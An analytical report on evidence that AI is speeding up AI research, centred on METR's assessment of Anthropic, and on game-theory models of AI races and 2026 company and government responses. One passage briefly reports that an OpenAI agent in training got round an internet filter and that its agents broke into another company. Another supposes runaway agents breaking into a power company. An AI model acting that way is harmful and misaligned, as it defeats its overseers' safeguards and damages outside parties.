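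What researchers would give up for their AI tools may be more revealing. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. A team willing to make that trade values the agents about as much as having 1.7 times as many staff. Answers to a hypothetical question aren't precise, and OpenAI's agents may be less useful than Anthropic's unreleased models. Still, 1.7 is far below 10, and having 1.7 times as many staff is worth less than having the same staff work 1.7 times as fast.

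Even if an uplift of 10 is right, whether acceleration will compound is a separate question. A loop with only 0.56 of the strength needed to sustain itself could still eventually double the pace of progress, so a doubling is consistent with both the early stage of an explosion and a loop that is about to level off. METR found no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which supports Cotra. But METR also said, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and that it was not confident in its assessment.

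Cotra's calculation weakens one sceptical argument. If AI labour has made algorithms improve two or three times as fast, it must have raised research input at least as much. That is more than unlimited labour could achieve if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weight. Experiment compute may still become the limit later, but if METR is right about what caused the speed-up, it doesn't seem to have been a tight limit at Anthropic in 2026. According to Mother Jones, Cotra thinks the debate badly needs more and better evidence.

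### What a three-month lead becomes

In a hypothetical race, two developers have the same number of chips, but one is three months behind. Before automation, software efficiency triples every year, so the leader's software is about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. Then the leader hands all its research to AI, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six weeks instead of seven and a half months. The follower does the same three months later, and its software improves along the same path. If labour and compute are strict complements, both developers speed up by a factor of only 1.9 at first, as in the earlier example.

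The table gives the leader's software efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

| Strength of the loop | 3 months after the leader automates | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, compute no obstacle | 4.2 | 13 | 180 |
| r = 1.2, labour partly replaces compute | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| r = 0.7, compute no obstacle | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Labour and compute strict complements | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

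If the loop sustains itself, the gap keeps growing, and the leader's advantage becomes enormous about a year and a half after automation. If it doesn't, the gap is widest when the follower automates its own research, then begins to close.

Unless compute is a strict limit, the leader's software is about four times as efficient after three months, whether or not the loop can sustain itself. So even people who expect the loop to die out have some reason to worry about those first months. But a rival could offset a fourfold software advantage with four times as many chips, while a 180-fold advantage would be too large to offset this way. With a weaker loop, a leader that wanted to turn its lead into lasting power would have to do it quickly.

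Measuring how much more research the same people do with the next model and no additional compute would best distinguish these cases. A company could give the new model to some teams at random, leave the others with the old one, and compare how much each group improved the efficiency of its software. Varying the teams' compute as well would show how far labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If r is about 1 and each additional point of capability brings more than 15 per cent more research, the loop can sustain itself. To find out whether r is about 1, outsiders would also need to know how much the companies spend on research staff, experiments and AI agents, and how fast their algorithms are improving.

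## What measurements inside AI companies show

Outsiders who want to know whether AI is speeding up AI research have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish about themselves. The biggest exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can check only part of the argument.

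### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to hinder it.

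Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also saw staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself, and interviewed about 15 key employees. The list of data that Mowshowitz quotes also includes records crediting individual people with particular advances.

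Anthropic withheld from METR a few things it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked entirely from records and interviews.

METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The result also surprised METR, which had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

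Most of the team came to believe that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, which would mean that a company makes about 16 months or three years of its former progress in a year.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

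Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models and tasks on one scale, so a model scores higher by solving harder tasks. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress as the two years before it.

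The uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests. Brinsa points out that the interval allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to compare. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies among the tasks. Nobody can measure directly whether going from a one-hour programming task to a one-day task is a bigger step than going from one minute to one hour. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster, while compressing it may leave hardly any acceleration. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

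*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR also thinks Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If so, some of the later gain was Anthropic catching up, which can happen without any change in the whole field's pace. Another worry is overfitting, where a model does better on familiar benchmarks than its general ability would justify.

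The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. From the public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos Preview in the spring and then continued at its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested two reasons such a jump might not last. Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model that used more compute, or Anthropic may have tuned it to the company's internal benchmarks.

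METR's data included three newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Their scores made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Haiku 5.5. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees gained access to them.

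All these scores come from tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Research also involves what METR calls "messy" tasks, such as deciding which of several disappointing results deserves another month of work. Good scores on gradable tasks can therefore exaggerate how useful a model is. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Models have improved since then, but their scores have risen too. However, METR notes that its index has sometimes understated how fast AI's real-world effects have grown, so the bias could be in either direction.

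### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More training compute makes models better, but growth at the old rate can only sustain the old pace of progress.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. But EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But hiring could explain the acceleration only if the research staff were growing faster than before or the new people were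 unusually good.

A change in training methods could also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that scores for reasoning models rise two to three times as fast as scores for other models. But developers switched to reasoning models near the start of METR's baseline period, so the switch can't easily explain another speed-up after October 2025. A later improvement in training might.

Compute for running models is harder to rule out than compute for training them. An agent that can spend more on a task has more chances to get it right, so scores may rise partly because a company pays for longer attempts. METR received figures on how much agents spent on the benchmark tasks, which would help check for this, but outsiders can't repeat the check. Anthropic also spends on AI agents that help with its research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their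 models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. If the acceleration depends on rapidly rising spending, it could fade when the spending levels off, even if the models keep improving.

So far, AI has mostly served as an assistant. EconoTimes reports that METR found AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks by itself, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. For now, this is what Ball calls weak recursion.

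The twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported came from informal Slack polls in which they voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put so little thought into their votes.

Even if the votes were accurate, they wouldn't mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose an experiment takes three days to prepare and two days to run. If AI makes the preparation 12 times as fast, the whole experiment still takes two and a quarter days, so the work goes only about 2.2 times as fast. The researcher may still feel 12 times as productive, because preparation is what takes up their working hours. Doubling the overall pace would require AI to make researchers' labour well over twice as productive, so the polls are consistent with the benchmarks, though this doesn't show that the polls are reliable.

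### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

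Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but it is the weakest support for the strongest claims. They can't examine most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. They also can't see the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic removed. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the coming year, and whether progress will accelerate further depends heavily on whether that is right.

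METR says that much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. One trustworthy reader may be enough when evidence clearly points one way, but here a second team might reach a different conclusion from the same documents, and nobody outside can tell how different. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

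Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

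His safety argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government agency or a second group of evaluators sworn to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it use a subpoena. McCandlish himself sees the assessment as an example of why outside evaluators are useful, since reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

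### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic assesses how close its models are to that threshold in published risk reports, and METR has reviewed two of them.

In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in May but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and had poorly framed, overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on this evidence alone,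 but its own tests showed that the model couldn't do research in some key fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR later estimated that this was already happening by the autumn.

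In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than a doubling. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga (2026). A test saturates when models do so well on it that it can no longer show whether the next model is better.

The private version of the report gave a different impression. Brinsa says its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".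 The public version erred in this direction even though Anthropic was about to sell shares and might have been expected to exaggerate how powerful its technology was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. After reading the assessment and the policy, Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

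The answer depends partly on whether the factor of 2 applies only to AI's contribution or to the whole acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the factor is about 1.8 on the first reading and 2 on the second. But METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so no existing measurement can distinguish 1.8 from 2. Somebody has to decide whether a company should act when its models have probably crossed such a threshold or wait until it is sure.

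METR did not publish its verdict on the July models until November, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

### Other measures, from the strongest to the weakest

A randomised trial is the best way to show that AI causes a speed-up. In 2025 METR ran one with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. They were allowed to use AI on only some tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the programmers believed that AI was making them faster.

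That result is out of date because it applies to the tools of early 2025. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but had only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who was willing to take part. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. A trial among a frontier developer's own researchers would face similar problems, but it would provide better evidence of cause and effect than anything METR was able to publish about Anthropic.

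The next best evidence is the trend in the capabilities of a company's models, as long as it includes unreleased models and the company also shares data on compute and staff. METR had this evidence at Anthropic. It can show that progress has sped up and rule out some explanations, but it can't isolate AI's contribution. METR described its access as unprecedented, and there is no comparable public assessment of OpenAI or Google. Public models give a rougher picture. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

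Tests on realistic tasks can show which parts of research AI can do, but not how much faster the whole process becomes. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI would have far less room to speed up code that experts had already tuned for a real training run. Tom's Hardware stresses that nobody has audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

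OpenAI's "research intern" is a claim about tasks too, so reaching that milestone doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

AI agents look less capable in real research than in the tests, judging by evidence such as the records that Naam cites from OpenAI and Google and the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. This is consistent with METR's finding, because agents that are poor at running a project can still save people days of work on each experiment, which is how METR thinks most of the acceleration at Anthropic came about. But it is a reason not to assume that AI will soon take over the rest of the research at the same rate.

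Results outside the companies are harder for a developer to manipulate. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for an effect of language models. These records cover people using every company's models, so they are better evidence of whether AI is speeding up research in general than of what is happening inside one laboratory. They also omit any algorithm that a company keeps secret.

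Revenue is another outside check, because customers pay for a model only if they find it useful enough. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 when he wrote. He explains that this apparent acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies, since Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and makes up a rising share of the total, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold.

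For example, if one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Combining several companies' models into one trend can produce the same effect.

Ratings of how much work AI "leads" depend on judgement at every step. Anthropic estimated that AI led about a quarter of its research and development in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's ratings that Claude will lead its internal research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The remaining work may be harder to hand over than the work AI already leads, and a task that AI leads under supervision still takes up a person's time.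 The ratings are more useful for showing where AI is taking over than for predicting when it will finish.

Surveys are easy to run and can cover things that nobody records. METR (2026), which surveyed AI use this year, calls them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. The most serious flaw is that people find complicated questions about quantities hard to answer accurately. METR asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced, because the two can differ widely. A researcher might use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, then look at only two. There is good reason to distrust a twelvefold figure from an emoji poll, because the programmers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

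Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged, and that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code as before. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it, including code they would never have written by hand. The 80 per cent figure would be the same whether an engineer had planned every function and let Claude type it out, or had described a goal in one sentence and approved whatever came back.

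## Whether rivals can hold back

A company that finds its models improving twice as fast as before may want to slow down, but if its rivals carry on, it gives up its lead and the danger remains. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the study of how each player's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do. Their results differ on how dangerous a race would be, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the rivals know and who suffers when something goes wrong.

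### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working well and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

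Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8, so the team gains about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces the gain by 0.005. Both teams therefore benefit from cutting safety, and they keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

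Both teams would have done better to stay at full safety. Each would still win half the time, and its AI would always work, so its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25.

When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Here µ measures how much skill matters, and e is the enmity between teams. In the two-team example, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero, while increasing the number of teams to five raises it to 80 per cent. A higher µ makes the race safer because a team gains less by reducing safety when skill matters more.

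### What the teams know about each other

The race is more dangerous when the teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

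A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. If both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close they are in capability. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can set its safety no higher than 0.3. Above that level, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. Aschenbrenner likewise argues that a country needs a large lead before it can be cautious.

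More teams nearly always make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a race among five. With µ, the importance of skill, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five.

The model has one winner, and the race happens only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's cheating or build a reputation. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. That is often wrong, since a company that catches a fault early may avoid a failed training run.

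### What later models change

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look at when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. On their account, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. A capable and very hostile state may not wait, so a very hostile state close behind the leader is more worrying than one far behind.

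Information about rivals' capabilities can also make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that two states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. They find that making capabilities public usually reduces the risk, compared with each state knowing only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. So publishing model capabilities should help if AI progress is gradual, but could be dangerous just before an intelligence explosion. A state that overestimates its rival may also take unnecessary risks.

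*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, presents an evolutionary model in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well rather than calculate the best move. Safe teams spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe teams skip the precautions and move faster but may suffer a setback. If supremacy takes ten development steps and unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, they need only seven rounds. When supremacy is this close, unsafe teams tend to win, which leaves society worse off. When it is far away, they have more time to suffer a setback. The model doesn't support regulation in every case, because sometimes the risk is small enough that society does better if teams take it.

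Rivals may also be able to make a bargain that neither wants to break. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Each side keeps its promise because it would otherwise lose the benefits. But when being first is worth a great deal, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

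### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that people who want to race usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues against them. Suppose two states can each hold back or race. Sole control of a safe superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and a disaster or a rival's victory is worth 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower progress and each gets 50. If only one races, it is sure to win, but there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, and haste raises the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

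| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| Race | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

Each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 40 instead of the 50 it would get if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this unless it can be enforced.

Now suppose the technology is much more dangerous, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster if one state races and 70 per cent if both do.

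| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| Race | 40, 0 | 15, 15 |

This is an assurance game. A state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because racing would give it a payoff of only 40. It should race only if it expects its rival to race. Neither state wants to cheat, so each needs confidence that the other will hold back.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should think states are in an assurance game, in which each does best to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but the greater that advantage, the more dangerous it is to race. A state that is falling behind would have a strong reason to attack before the leader gets there.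 A technology that powerful would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, which is more likely if they hurry. And a government that won would have more power than its own courts and voters could check.

In the example, holding back together becomes better than racing alone once the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent. The threshold would be much lower for a state that considers extinction far worse than losing to a rival. If a disaster is worth −400 instead of 0, it falls to 10 per cent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

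*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals will race however terrible the disaster might be. A disaster would hit everyone, whoever caused it, so a state that is sure its rival will race can't protect itself much by holding back and may as well try to win. This explains how two frightened governments could end up racing. But in the assurance game above, each would still prefer to hold back if it could expect the same from the other.

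Katzke and Futerman's argument works only on governments that believe in the danger. If one state puts the chance of disaster at 60 per cent and knows that its rival puts it at 10 per cent, the first state should expect the rival to race, and then it does better to race as well. Convincing only one government is therefore not enough. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a government that starts early out of fear may provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back.

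### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its AI models, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race predicts when every team knows the others' capabilities, since the leading team in that model is only as careful as its lead allows.

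In June the company added that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (2026) said this was "obviously not going to happen". A company in an assurance game would sensibly set such a condition, but so would a company that wanted to look willing to stop without ever having to. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the company works for a law that would bind everyone.

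Anthropic has done poorly on that test so far. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote on X that the company had used its influence to support only one federal bill (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock says he would be glad if Anthropic proved him wrong.

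OpenAI has paused more than once. On 18 August it announced that it had, for two weeks, stopped one kind of reinforcement learning used to prepare models for release. Its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. After an agent in training got round an internet filter on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about it.

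In a pure prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI wouldn't have paused while its competitors carried on. But it had its own reasons to pause: its agents had broken into another company, it faced a Senate investigation, and a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. In Han and colleagues' basic model, too, setbacks fall on the team that took the risk. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will slow down to avoid harm to itself. They are much weaker evidence that a company would slow down to avoid a danger to everyone, when a competitor could cause the same disaster a month later.

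Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is more informative, because no incident forced it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has put off the general release of some models. Smaller research projects will continue, so the delay should set progress back by less than six weeks. Amodei still calls the delay substantial, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks is half its lead.

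Neither company stopped releasing models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno points out that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month it announced the delay. The site also notes that before selling shares, Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. By then OpenAI had GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

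Companies have sometimes matched each other's promises. When Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei describes one way this can happen without an agreement. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Keeping such promises is also harder than matching them, as the evaluators' limited access has shown.

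### Trying to agree on a limit

A formal limit is harder for companies to agree on. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, and Amodei concedes that some useful coordination would need the government's help, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The companies would also have to agree on what to limit. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would commit not to go below an agreed value until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman supported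 the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

Perplexity is attractive for setting limits because it tracks what a model has learned, however efficiently the developer trained it. But scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text it uses for the test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. It also reports that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date.

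The perplexity measure also covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and reasoning models, so a perplexity limit would have missed it.

OpenAI admitted that publishing its figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this could make a very decisive race more dangerous. Yet companies can't agree on a limit without revealing something about how close they are to it.

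The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is the broadest agreement so far. The Associated Press reported that its terms were internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It could still be useful as a place to negotiate. Altman notes that the companies promised in it to establish safety standards, and he thinks discussing perplexity could help them do so.

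### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Governments could enforce a limit on their own companies, but they have agreed on much less. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) says in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Neither side has said which incidents it would report or what it would tell the other.

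An incident channel between the US and China could prevent an accidental war. If runaway AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the channel wouldn't slow anyone's AI development. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

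Before Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

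The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement seems to go further, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer approves whatever the computer recommends.

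Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to slow down. In September Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he didn't want to "open it up". That position rules out the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader shares other discoveries in return for restraint. America sells China some advanced chips, but in return it asks for a share of the revenue, not a limit on AI.

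Xi urged the US and China at the Shenzhen meeting to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He didn't propose a limit on China's own development. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called in September for slower progress, the Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

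The two governments are behaving as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, or as if they thought the danger was small. The second explanation fits Trump's public statements better. It also means that *The Manhattan Trap* hasn't really been tested, because its argument is about what a government should do once it believes that superintelligence is both close and likely to escape control.

### What inspectors would have to find

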